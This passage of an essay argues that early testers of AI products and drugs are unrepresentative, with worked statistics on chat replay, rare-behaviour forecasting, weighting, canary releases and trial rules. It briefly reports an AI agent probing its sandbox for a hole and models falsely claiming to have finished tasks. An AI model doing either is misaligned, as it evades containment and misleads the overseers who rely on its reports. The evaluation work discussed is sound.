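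Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any difference from real use had to come from flaws in the replay system. These flaws accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. That suggests what people typed didn't change drastically from one model to the next.

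It is less clear why the forecast for emotional reliance was too low. Replay reuses the user's conversation with the old model and tests only one new reply. If GPT-5.4's manner led people to confide in it more over several weeks, replay couldn't have shown that. But in early experiments, replaying several exchanges didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### People and uses that old conversations leave out

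Williams and colleagues' sample excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees and business customers. Someone asking about an abusive husband may be more likely than most users to choose a Temporary Chat. If so, the replay under-represents such conversations, and the comparison after release can't reveal this because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the real traffic.

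Past conversations come from people who already use the product. They can't show what newcomers will ask, or how people who gave up after a bad experience would have fared with the new model. A company with a new product has no conversations to replay.

New abilities also create new uses. Williams and colleagues say their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. When Google launched AI Overviews, hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, so replaying old searches would have missed its bad answer to that question. A million past conversations will probably not include a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but that works only if the old conversations include the risky kind.

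Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, the researchers had another model simulate the result of each action, using the original record and a copy of the code from that time. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The original record is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, such as spending an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox. After an incident of that kind, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the mix and length of the tasks a model does in real use.

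Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same procedure to WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Like members of an opt-in beta, they were volunteers, and they knew that others might read what they wrote.

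The volunteers' old conversations still predicted the rates of misbehaviour in recent OpenAI models to within a factor of about three on average, so for common faults in ordinary chat it didn't matter much who had been typing. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with long tasks and tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they are also of little use for finding harms that build up over hundreds of messages.

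### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

All of these substitutes produce far fewer conversations than a wide release, so by the rule of three they can miss faults that appear later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by recording more than whether the model failed.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It may refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and explain it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the bad answer the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for every question in a test, including those that produced no bad answers, by reading the model's internal probabilities or by asking the same question many times. They then look only at the worst questions. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that just 1 question in n reaches, they find that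 roughly

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten worst questions in the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the left-hand side by the same proportion. Suppose that the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm (in base 10) has gone from −6 to −4, which is two-thirds of its former size. The forecast applies the same two-thirds again:

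| Number of questions | Chance of a bad answer to the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

According to the forecast, by 100,000 questions somebody will probably have found one that gets a bad answer on one attempt in sixty. A developer who stopped at 1,000 questions and saw no bad answers might think the model is safe.

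Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across a wider range of test sizes. A factor of ten is a large margin, but a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions did worse and underestimated the danger far more often. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of questions, but they didn't have the resources to check.

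The method assumes that the test questions and later questions come from the same distribution. In the experiments they did, because one model wrote both sets with the same instructions. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the questions change, and they point out that real attackers adapt to the model and that users start using it in new settings. They suggest drawing test questions from past usage or a small beta test.

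With those sources, the forecast still depends on who is in the cohort. If enthusiasts supply the test questions, the forecast is for the worst question in a million from enthusiasts. A person in a manic episode may write things that no enthusiast would, and the ten worst questions in the test don't show how the model would answer them. Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast from live traffic after release, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in what people ask, but by then the people missing from the test are already using the product.

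## Can weighting correct a skewed cohort?

A maker that cannot recruit a representative cohort can try to correct the results afterwards by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented. Unlike simulating users, weighting relies on what happened to real people. It works only if the maker knows which harm modifiers are out of proportion and the cohort includes at least some people of every kind.

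### The steps

1. List the harm modifiers.
2. Measure each one in the cohort and in the eventual population. The population is usually harder to measure because it doesn't exist yet, so the maker has to estimate it from customers of an earlier version, a census or a disease registry.
3. For each group, divide its share of the population by its share of the cohort. The result is the weight of each member.
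4. Recalculate the rate of harm, counting each person as many times as their weight.
5. Check coverage by looking for groups that the cohort lacks or barely includes.

In the earlier example, the high-risk 10% of eventual users have a 2% chance of harm and the rest 0.1%, which makes the true rate 0.29%. Suppose 10,000 people test the product and only 100 of them are high-risk. Weighting the cohort to match the population counts each high-risk person 10 times (10% divided by 1%) and each of the others about 0.91 times (90% divided by 99%).

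We would expect 2 cases of harm among the high-risk testers and about 10 among the rest. Without weights, that is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. Weighting counts the 2 cases as 20 and the 10 as about 9, which gives the correct rate of 0.29%.

The weighted estimate is right on average, but the estimate from any single trial could be far off, because each case among the 100 high-risk testers adds 0.1 percentage points to it. The table assumes that the other testers have the expected number of cases.

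| Cases among the 100 high-risk testers | Chance | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.19% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.29% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.39% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 0.49% or more |

If no high-risk testers are harmed, weighting makes the product look slightly safer than the raw count does, because multiplying their zero cases by ten still gives zero. The maker should report the high-risk group separately. By the rule of three, zero cases among 100 high-risk testers is consistent with a rate of up to about 3% in that group, which would put the overall rate at about 0.39%.

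Whether weighting is worth doing depends on the size of the cohort. The next table compares cohorts of different sizes, each 1% high-risk, and gives the size of the random sample that would have the same mean squared error.

| Testers | High-risk testers | Equivalent random sample, unweighted | Equivalent random sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 700 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 950 | 1,400 |
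| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990 | 142,000 |

Weighting makes the estimate less accurate with a thousand testers, because the result then depends heavily on ten people, but with a million testers it removes the error that adding more testers could not reduce.

### What weighting assumes

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, states the two assumptions formally. One is external overlap, which is the same idea as coverage. For every combination of traits found in the eventual population,

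0 < Pr(in the cohort | traits) < 1

If the cohort includes no high-risk people, calculating the weight in step 3 means dividing by zero, and no other weight helps. A maker can check for missing groups by counting, at least for the traits it has measured, as Stavova and colleagues did with the types of computer in ESET's beta.

The other assumption, external unconfoundedness, is that among people with the same measured traits, being in the cohort is unrelated to how strongly the product affects them. If a phase 1 clinic gives extra weight to its few volunteers over 50, those volunteers are still people who were healthy enough to enrol and who may have tolerated a dozen earlier drugs. The clinic can't detect this bias from its own results, because they don't include the people who would react differently.

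Measuring a trait badly causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the maker in the example identifies high-risk people by questionnaire, but half of the high-risk people have a kidney disease they don't know about. The weighted estimate would then average about 0.20%, so weighting would correct only half of the error.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) derives a similar result for matching, a method closely related to weighting. In its simplified model, researchers match one collection of photographs to another on a trait estimated from n yes-or-no judgements of each photograph. Matching closes only a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the gap between the two collections, where α and β describe how the trait varies among the photographs. If α + β is 10, ten judgements per photograph would close half the gap, and ninety would close nine-tenths.

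### The Opower trials

Opower, an American company, sends households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, 58 utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials involving 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. These trials measured a benefit rather than a harm, but the statistical problem is the same.

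Conditions were unusually good, since every site had a control group, the letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year. Allcott began with 12 household traits and kept the four that clearly changed the effect at the first ten sites: electricity use relative to neighbours, electric heating, a swimming pool and house size. He made one prediction by weighting the early households to match the later sites' averages, and another by assuming savings rose or fell in a straight line with each trait.

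| | Saving in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by weighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by the straight-line method | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

Weighting barely changed the estimate and left it 0.41 percentage points too high. The straight-line method's estimate was 0.66 points too high, which was worse than making no adjustment. That method raised the prediction because more of the later households had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings at the early sites. If Opower had sent the letters nationwide, errors of this size would have overstated first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

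The early sites differed from later ones mostly in features of the utility, not of the household. The first utilities to sign up tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded customers, who responded more strongly. For-profit utilities, where the letters worked less well, mostly waited for the early results. The household traits didn't include utility ownership. They did include income, education and hybrid cars, but Allcott's procedure dropped these because they didn't clearly predict savings within the first ten sites. Similar measures did predict savings when he compared whole utilities.

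The first ten sites also covered the later ones poorly. The utilities at 61 of the 101 later sites had traits outside the range of the first ten, and the predictions for those sites had larger errors. A cohort of half a million households can evidently still be too small if it includes only ten settings.

Some of the difference was deliberate. Utilities often started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and then extended the programme to others. Each new site at the same utility saved about 0.09 points less than the one before.

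Measured differences between utilities explained just under a third of the decline in savings over time. Allcott therefore doubts that even all 111 sites could give an unbiased forecast for the whole country. When he used the early sites to learn how utilities' traits affected savings, the adjustment was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. Beyond that it helped, but picking sites at random would have done better still. (The next section discusses how to choose a better cohort in the first place.)

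### Why a trial elsewhere still beat a local comparison

Allcott also tested whether a company would do better to drop controlled trials in unusual places and observe every site instead. He estimated the savings at the first ten sites as if they had no control groups. Comparing each household's use before and after the letters, with an allowance for weather, gave a saving of 2.92%. Allowing for changes at other utilities in the same state gave 2.88%. The true figure was 1.67%, so the errors were roughly two to three times as large as those from predicting the later sites. He also found that trial results from other sites predicted a given site's savings better than an estimate made at that site without a control group.

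By the same reasoning, a randomised canary among unrepresentative users may be more informative than a before-and-after comparison of everyone. But this evidence comes from only one programme, and electricity use changes for many reasons unrelated to a letter, whereas a crash that happens only in the new version can be attributed to that version without a control group.

Comparisons without random assignment can sometimes work. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young, Ngatia and Dillon, 2026) studies a new feature that Microsoft gave to some users at random while others opted in, and reports that recovering the true effect from the opt-in users is feasible. Earlier tests of such methods, starting with Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a job training scheme, had mixed results. Young and colleagues could also compare their estimates with the randomised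 result, which a maker relying only on an opt-in beta cannot do.

### Firefox's beta users

Mozilla releases new versions of its Firefox browser to enthusiasts on its Nightly channel, then to beta users, and finally to everyone. Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010) reported that, of more than 30,000 beta users surveyed, 96% were men, over 75% were under 35, and 71% rated their technical skills as advanced. Mozilla called the group far from representative and planned to recruit the missing groups. If half of Firefox's eventual users were women, weighting would have counted each woman in the beta about 12 times. But that would help only if women met different faults from men, and browser crashes depend much more on the computer than on the user's sex.

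Mozilla's *Size WebRender experiment for release 66* has figures for a more useful trait, which is whether a user's graphics set-up qualified for WebRender. WebRender is a newer way of drawing web pages with the computer's graphics processor. About 2.5% of beta users had a qualifying set-up, compared with 5% of release users, so each qualifying beta user should count about twice. Weighting could have made the beta group more representative, but Mozilla calculated that it needed four to five times as many people as it had in the beta to detect a 5% worsening in performance reliably.

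Mozilla could sometimes check directly whether volunteers were representative, because nearly every copy of Firefox reported its start-up time. Fewer than 3% of the pre-release users whom Mozilla asked had agreed to share detailed performance data. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) concluded that these volunteers' start-up times were representative. That conclusion is firmer than its figures justify, because they allow for the volunteers' browsers having started anywhere from about 10% faster to 6% slower. An earlier comparison, in Mozilla's *Determine how representative telemetry pings are of general population*, had found some significant differences. Similar start-up times also wouldn't show that the volunteers' browsers crashed as often as other users' did.

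Mozilla later worked on matching, in which analysts find beta users who resemble release users on measured traits and compare the two groups. This amounts to giving some beta users a weight of zero, so it depends on the same assumptions as weighting. Ecosyste.ms' *mozilla/ff-subbeta-beta-release-matching*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, records that Mozilla created a repository for this work in September 2019 and last updated it in November 2021. The entry doesn't describe the method or its accuracy, so it doesn't show whether matching worked.

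If matching did succeed, it doesn't seem to have solved the problem of crashes. Mujahid, Costa and Castelluccio (2024), in *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels*, still present a way to predict release crashes from Nightly as something that developers need. Two of the three worked at Mozilla. They describe several obstacles that no weighting of users would remove:

- Developers keep fixing bugs, so a crash that is common in one version may be rare in the next.
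- Some experimental features are switched on for everyone in Nightly but for only some users of later versions.
- Mozilla releases updates gradually, so early crash counts are too low.

They also describe a network bug that made Firefox stop responding. It was already in the Nightly and beta versions, but it affected so few people there that developers overlooked it until the full release. Weighting might have raised its priority if someone had known which users were prone to it and how common they were among release users.

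Weighting cannot reveal a crash if no tester reports it. Before releasing Firefox 23, Mozilla failed to detect a crash connected with Radeon graphics cards. In its review, Mozilla blamed the small number of people testing the release build. It proposed sending that build to the whole beta audience a few days early, so that more people could report problems.

The best evidence that weighting can work on software still comes from Windows 7. Li and colleagues removed a good part of the betas' error by matching them to the released version on types of use, and they could check the result because they had post-release data.

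### How strong would a missing harm modifier have to be?

Nobody can rule out an unmeasured harm modifier, but a maker can calculate how strong one would have to be to overturn a finding of safety. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Suppose that, whatever their other traits, people with the unmeasured trait face k times the risk of everyone else. They make up a share u of the eventual population and a share c of the cohort after weighting. Then

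true rate ÷ weighted rate = (1 + u(k − 1)) / (1 + c(k − 1))

Suppose the weighted rate is 0.29%, as in the example, and the maker would cancel the release if the true rate were 0.5% or more. The true rate would have to be at least about 1.72 times the estimate for the maker to cancel. The table shows how large k must be for the true rate to reach that level.

| Share of eventual users with the trait | No one in the cohort has it | It is half as common in the cohort |
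|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 times the risk | 526 times |
| 5% | 15 times | 106 times |
| 10% | 8 times | 53 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 27 times |

The maker then has to judge whether such a trait is plausible. In the study of cancer drugs described earlier, patients near the top of the risk range suffered about 2.5 times as much harm as those near the bottom. A trait of that strength would overturn the finding only if nearly half of the eventual users had it and no tester did. But the measured trait in the example multiplies risk by 20 and was ten times rarer in the cohort than in the population. A second, unmeasured trait just like it would put the true rate at about 0.7%.

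How far an estimate moves after adjusting for measured traits can be a poor guide to how far unmeasured traits would move it. In the Opower study, weighting moved the estimate from 1.67% to 1.66%, which would have suggested that almost no bias remained, but the real error was 0.41 percentage points. Allcott warns that inferring the remaining bias from the size of the adjustment would have worked badly there.

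If no one in the cohort was harmed, the calculation has to start from the highest rate of harm that the result allows, which is about 0.1% for 3,000 testers. If a tenth of the eventual users have a trait that no tester had, the overall rate would reach 0.5% only if between 4% and 5% of the users with that trait were harmed. For a drug, a doctor who knows how it affects the body may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

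## Who should be let in first, and how should access widen?

Weighting cannot account for people who never entered the cohort, so a maker does better to choose the right cohort at the start. Researchers disagree about who should be in it. Some want a uniform group of robust people who can consent, while others argue that leaving vulnerable people out only postpones the risk to them until nobody is monitoring for harm.

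### The case for a uniform first group

*Why representativeness should be avoided* (Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch, 2013) accepts that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples, but denies that a scientific study should aim for one. *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (Rothman, 2014) compares human studies with experiments on mice. Biologists prefer mice with the same genes and living conditions, so that only the treatment can explain a difference between them. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied smoking and death among male British doctors, and researchers still regard the findings as widely applicable, although the doctors were unlike most smokers in sex, class and nationality.

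There is also an ethical argument. In 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that no human had taken before, and all six were soon in intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but frail patients might not have. (The clinic had dosed them minutes apart. If it had waited a day after the first man, it would have harmed only one.)

### Cause, frequency and variation

Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, broadly agrees with Rothman and his colleagues but separates two kinds of study. Studies of whether one thing causes another need a fair comparison, and doctors routinely apply their results to patients in other countries many years later. Studies of how often something happens need a representative sample. A company deciding whether to release a product needs to know both whether it can cause a harm and how many people it will hurt, and a uniform cohort can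 answer only the first question.

Even that answer may hold only for people like those in the cohort. Rothman gives an example, though he uses it to make a different point. Large observational studies had suggested that hormones taken after menopause reduce heart disease, but two randomised trials found either no effect or an increased risk. Miguel Hernán and colleagues showed that the women in the two kinds of study differed in age and in time since menopause, and that these differences could explain all of the apparent disagreement. A maker who had tested the hormones in only one of those groups would have had a clear result and no reason to suspect that it didn't apply to the other.

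Other epidemiologists objected that volunteers can distort a causal comparison too. In a large American study of volunteers, heavy drinkers had fewer strokes, although alcohol raises blood pressure. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are probably healthier in other ways than most heavy drinkers.

Even a perfectly representative cohort has a weakness, because it includes few people from any rare group. When an effect may vary with some trait, Rothman recommends spreading participants evenly across the range of that trait. He cites a trial of darbepoetin alfa, an anaemia drug, in 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease. Among patients who had never had a stroke, 2% of those on placebo and 4% on the drug had one during the trial. Among patients with a previous stroke, the figures were 4% and 12%. The drug therefore added 2 percentage points of risk in one group and 8 in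 the other, but the investigators dismissed the difference because it wasn't statistically significant. Enrolling extra patients with a previous stroke would have made the difference easier to confirm.

Not everyone accepts this advice. Stang and Jöckel argued that representative samples do help researchers study how effects vary, and Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014), in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*, replied that they don't. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, think the dispute mixes up two goals. A representative sample gives the average effect in the population, while a sample with extra people from rare groups shows how the effect varies. Weighting can also recover the average from the second kind of sample.

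Sikorski and colleagues also argue that a sample only has to match the population in the other direct causes of the outcome, which for our purposes are mostly the harm modifiers, and that the product has to work the same way in both. Their example is efavirenz, an HIV drug that American regulators approved in 1998 after testing in the United States. It caused more side effects in Zimbabwe, where a gene variant that slows the body's breakdown of the drug is much more common. A trial with the same proportion of people with that variant as Zimbabwe could have given a useful warning even if it differed from Zimbabwe in most other respects.

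There is a good argument for uniformity among the first few people to try something new, and in studies of how a harm comes about, but it doesn't justify using a uniform group to forecast how many people a wide release will hurt. Some recent work gives more weight to representation. *Representation and generalizability in clinical research* treats it as a benchmark of rigour, and notes that in 2025 the US National Institutes of Health began requiring its grant reviewers to complete two trainings that emphasise generalisable results.

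### Pregnancy and the risk that exclusion moves

Trials often exclude pregnant and breastfeeding women and withdraw participants who become pregnant, according to *Update on ICH Guidelines E21 & E22*. Many of these women need medicines anyway, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E21 guideline on inclusion of pregnant and breastfeeding individuals*, so their doctors have to prescribe without data. Excluding them reduces the sponsor's risk, but the women still take the drug, and usually nobody records what happens to them in a way that would help the next patient.

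Thalidomide is a better argument for including pregnant women in trials than for excluding them, though it is usually cited for exclusion. Doctors prescribed it for morning sickness in the late 1950s without adequate evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, and without a small, closely watched group of pregnant women having taken it first. It injured roughly 10,000 babies. Estimates of the risk to a baby exposed in the critical early weeks start at around one in five. At that rate, following 14 pregnancies exposed in those weeks gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one injured baby, and the injuries were so unusual that a second would have alarmed any doctor who knew of both.

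The case for including pregnant women in trials of a new drug is stronger after other adults have taken it and researchers have tested it in animals for harm to the fetus, but before thousands of pregnant women receive it in ordinary practice. The case for including them among the first people to take the drug is weaker because a fetus can't consent and the woman may have a safer alternative.

### Chatbots and minors

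Excluding people from early tests protects them less well in AI than in medicine. A doctor can refuse to prescribe a drug to someone the trial didn't cover, but nobody controls access to a general-purpose chatbot in this way. People the company left out of its tests can start using it on the day of release.

OpenAI's terms allow users aged 13 and over. A company that tests only on adults and then admits 13-year-olds is still trying its product on teenagers, but without a comparison group, specific consent from their parents or any follow-up. Excluding minors from testing protects them only if the company also keeps them out of the release.

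The opposing argument is also serious. To recruit teenagers in order to see whether a chatbot harms them is to expose them knowingly, even if their parents agree. A company can respect both arguments by changing the order:

1. Healthy adults try the model first.
2. Adults with a relevant vulnerability, such as past depression, use it while a clinician follows them. Some of them should be 18 to 21 years old.
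3. Teenagers who aren't in crisis use it, with their own agreement and a parent's, and with a trained person who can step in.
4. Only then does the company open the model to teenagers generally. Until that point they keep a restricted version.

An 18-year-old is an imperfect stand-in for a 14-year-old, and a teenager who knows that an adult may read the conversation will probably write different things. Drug regulators face a similar problem. They often accept evidence that a drug works in adults as partial evidence that it works in children, but they usually still ask for studies of dose and safety in children.

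### Designing the cohort

The maker should first list the people the product will eventually reach, so that outsiders can later compare the list with who used it. The list should include people the terms of use allow but the marketing doesn't target, and people who never use the product but may be affected by it. Most of the women in Grok's sexualised images hadn't asked for them, and a canary release that recorded harm only to users would have missed the harm to these women.

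The organization running a trial or release should then list the traits likely to make harm more common or more severe, using complaints about earlier versions, case reports and advice from people who treat the relevant illness. It also has to set the cutoff for each high-risk group. Rothman points out that dividing Americans into fifths by vitamin C intake would hide the cause of scurvy, because the disease affects only people who get less than about 10 milligrams a day, a fraction of 1% of the population. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by studying the fifth of its users who talk the most, when the harm might be limited to the few who talk all night.

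The maker should draw the canary group at random from everyone eligible, because an opt-in group would again be mostly enthusiasts. It should also assign versions by person rather than by request. If each message goes to a randomly chosen version, the same person may use both in one evening, and nobody can trace a harm that develops slowly to either one.

Random assignment raises a problem of consent. Most people would accept a company testing a new menu on them without asking, but a change that could plausibly cause serious harm is different. If the company asks for consent, some people will refuse, and the participants will again be volunteers. A reasonable compromise is to invite people at random and use data the company already holds to compare those who accept with those who decline. The comparison won't remove the bias, but it gives some idea of its direction.

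A random canary includes high-risk people whom nobody is watching, so the maker should study a supervised group of higher-risk adults before the canary grows large. Clinics and patient organisations can help find them. Supervision will make the product look safer than it is in ordinary use, as blood tests did for spironolactone. The maker should therefore count every time a supervisor steps in, much as Tesla could have learned from the times careful drivers took over.

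### How many people the cohort needs

As calculated earlier, a maker needs about 150 high-risk users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 2% of them. The table shows how large a random canary must be to include enough high-risk users, for that rate of harm and two others.

| Harm per high-risk user | High-risk users for a 95% chance of at least one case | Random canary if 10% of users are high-risk | Random canary if 1% are |
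|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

These canary sizes would include 150 high-risk people on average, but a random draw will sometimes include fewer. To be 95% sure of getting at least 150, the maker would need about 1,700 users in the first case and 17,100 in the second.

On average, the canary of 15,000 and a supervised group of 150 expose the same number of high-risk people to the product, and we would expect about three of them to come to harm in each. In the supervised group, somebody is there to notice and help. Only the canary shows how common high-risk users are and how the product behaves without supervision.

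One case is often not enough to show that the product caused the harm. Suppose that 1% of high-risk users would have suffered the same harm in that period without the product, and that 3% suffer it with the product. A comparison group of 150 high-risk people without the product would then have a 78% chance of including at least one case. A study would need about 770 high-risk people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If 10% of users are high-risk, the maker would need about 7,700 people in the canary and as many in the comparison group, or 77,000 in each if 1% are.

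Even a large experiment can miss a harm if many of the people in it never use the new feature. Rothman notes that researchers usually compare people in randomised trials by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they took the drug. This makes effects look smaller, which he considers unacceptable in a trial looking for harm. If a quarter of the canary opens a new voice mode that harms 2% of its users, the rate of harm across the whole canary will be 0.5%. The maker should report both figures, and compare the people who opened voice mode with similar people in the other group.

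### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before it sees any results, the maker also has to decide what would make it stop widening access. A team that has spent months on a release will find reasons to discount an awkward case, as OpenAI discounted its testers' unease about the sycophantic update. The table compares three stopping rules for a maker that watches 150 high-risk people for a harm that almost never happens without the product.

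| Pause after | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of pausing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 95% | 14% |
| 2 cases | 80% | 1% |
| 3 cases | 58% | 0.05% |

Pausing after one case is clearly right for a death or a suicide attempt, because a false alarm means a few weeks' delay and an investigation. For a milder harm, two cases may be a better rule. The person who can order the pause should not be responsible for the launch date.

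A full plan for a product whose one high-risk group makes up 10% of users might look like this. The durations are only examples.

| Stage | Who takes part | Number | Length | What stops the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff and healthy adult volunteers | 300 | 2 weeks | Any serious harm |
| 2 | Supervised higher-risk adults | 150 | 3 months | One serious case, or frequent interventions by supervisors |
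| 3 | Random canary and random comparison group | 7,700 in each | 3 months | More harm in the canary than in the comparison group, overall or among high-risk users |
| 4 | 1%, then 10%, then everyone except the comparison group | Depends on the product | 1 month per step | The same, plus any new kind of harm |

A clean result at stage 1 rules out only harms that affect more than about 1% of robust adults, so it justifies only starting stage 2. If there are several high-risk groups, the maker would need 150 supervised people in each. The plan takes about eight months, far longer than most software companies wait.

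### Where short canaries fail

Google's engineers have good reasons for their much shorter tests. They say a canary's length has to fit the pace of releases. A team that releases daily can't run each canary for a week without overlapping them, and the engineers strongly advise against overlap because the canaries' effects can mix. They don't think a canary has to be especially large to catch critical faults, and they say it needs less traffic when the requests are more alike. They recommend ranking possible measurements by how well each reflects problems users would notice, and using perhaps no more than a dozen.

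Most of this suits a web server, where a fault produces an error within seconds, better than it suits a chatbot. Requests to a chatbot are extremely varied, so its canary needs more traffic than one for a service that looks up prices, and harms such as a user's deepening delusion don't produce an error code. Google also suggests setting a canary's size and length from the record of past canaries instead of hypothetical worst cases, but a new product has no record, and most records won't include rare disasters.

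Adding users can make up for a short test only if the risk is steady over time. If a product harms 2% of high-risk users each month at a constant rate, then testing 600 of them for a week provides roughly as much evidence as testing 150 for a month. But a one-week test would miss a harm that appears only after two months of use, however many users it included.

A company that releases every week can't wait two months for each version. It can keep a random group of users on the old version, or without the new feature, while everyone else moves ahead, then compare the two groups after several months. The comparison can show that something did damage, but not which release was responsible. The company should also follow people who stop using the product, since the harm may be why they left. It has to give the comparison group security and safety fixes, which makes the comparison less fair, but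 I would accept that.

Drug regulators may be moving towards shorter pauses as well. In April, the FDA (2026) announced two cancer trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, that will send it safety signals and results as they arise. It rightly met each company first to establish the criteria for reporting a signal. The agency also hopes to shrink or eliminate the gap between trial phases. Much of that gap is paperwork, but it also gives slow harms time to appear in the first participants before more people take the drug. A sponsor that closes the gap should still follow those early participants for as long as it would have otherwise.

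### The rules for drug trials in late 2026

A 2022 US law requires companies to submit a diversity action plan before the main trials of a drug or device. Companies must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them and explain how they will meet them, according to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*. The FDA published draft guidance in June 2024 but removed it from its website in January 2025, after President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. A court ordered the agency to restore deleted pages, and the draft returned on 12 February, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order*.

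The draft's return didn't bring the requirement into force, which AgencyIQ's *Status check* says the FDA can't do without final guidance. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then Trump's nominee for health secretary, told senators he would finalise it, but in June *Future Of US FDA's Diversity Action Plan Guidance 'Up In The Air'* (Sutter, 2025) reported that its timing and content were still uncertain as the legal deadline approached. By December, Abaluck and colleagues were describing the draft as withdrawn, which may refer to the removal in January or to a later decision. Either way, the duty seems to exist in law but not to operate in practice. The FDA still wants women in trials. In January 2026 it reissued its guidance on enrolling them, without the earlier references to gender and diversity (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references*).

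The rules on pregnancy are unfinished too. In May 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree common guidelines, endorsed a draft guideline, *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials* (2025). It has since collected comments, and *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21* gives the beginning of 2028 as the earliest date for the final version.

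### Reporting how risky the participants are

Abaluck and colleagues, who found that enrolment in cancer trials falls as patients' risk rises, propose a different kind of rule. The sponsor would first state which patients the drug is for. It would then compare the average age, illnesses and frailty of those patients with those expected in the trial, and use a risk model to estimate how much the trial is likely to understate serious harm. The sponsor would change its recruitment to reduce that estimate, and would report the predicted risk of both groups when it applied for approval. After approval, regulators would check whether the patients taking the drug matched the sponsor's description, and would impose fines or other penalties if they didn't.

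Under this rule, the sponsors of the cancer trials described earlier would have had to report that their participants were at lower risk than the intended patients. I think the rule would find harm better than a diversity plan, because it directly measures what matters for safety. It needs only averages, which trials could collect cheaply. The final check also discourages sponsors from describing their future patients as healthier than they will be.

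Abaluck and colleagues considered whether the rule could backfire, since a sponsor that changed who enrols to correct its estimate of harm might make its estimate of benefit less accurate. Their calculations suggest this is unlikely for cancer drugs, because the patients most harmed by a drug benefit only slightly more than others. They say they haven't settled whether representativeness is worth its cost, because some patients are expensive to enrol and a trial of high-risk patients can sometimes detect an effect with fewer people.

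Another weakness of the proposal is that a sponsor could match the average risk by enrolling many medium-risk patients and none at the highest risk. It would be safer to require a minimum number of high-risk participants as well. Abaluck and colleagues calculate that a three-month trial needs about 350 patients from the riskiest 30%. To include that many, a trial needs 2,273 participants in total under present enrolment and 1,133 under proportional enrolment.

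The model covers only cancer drugs, and other diseases would need their own models, but a chatbot company could adapt the idea quite easily. OpenAI, for example, already estimates the share of its weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, and could publish the same figure for the people in each A/B test.

### The rules for AI

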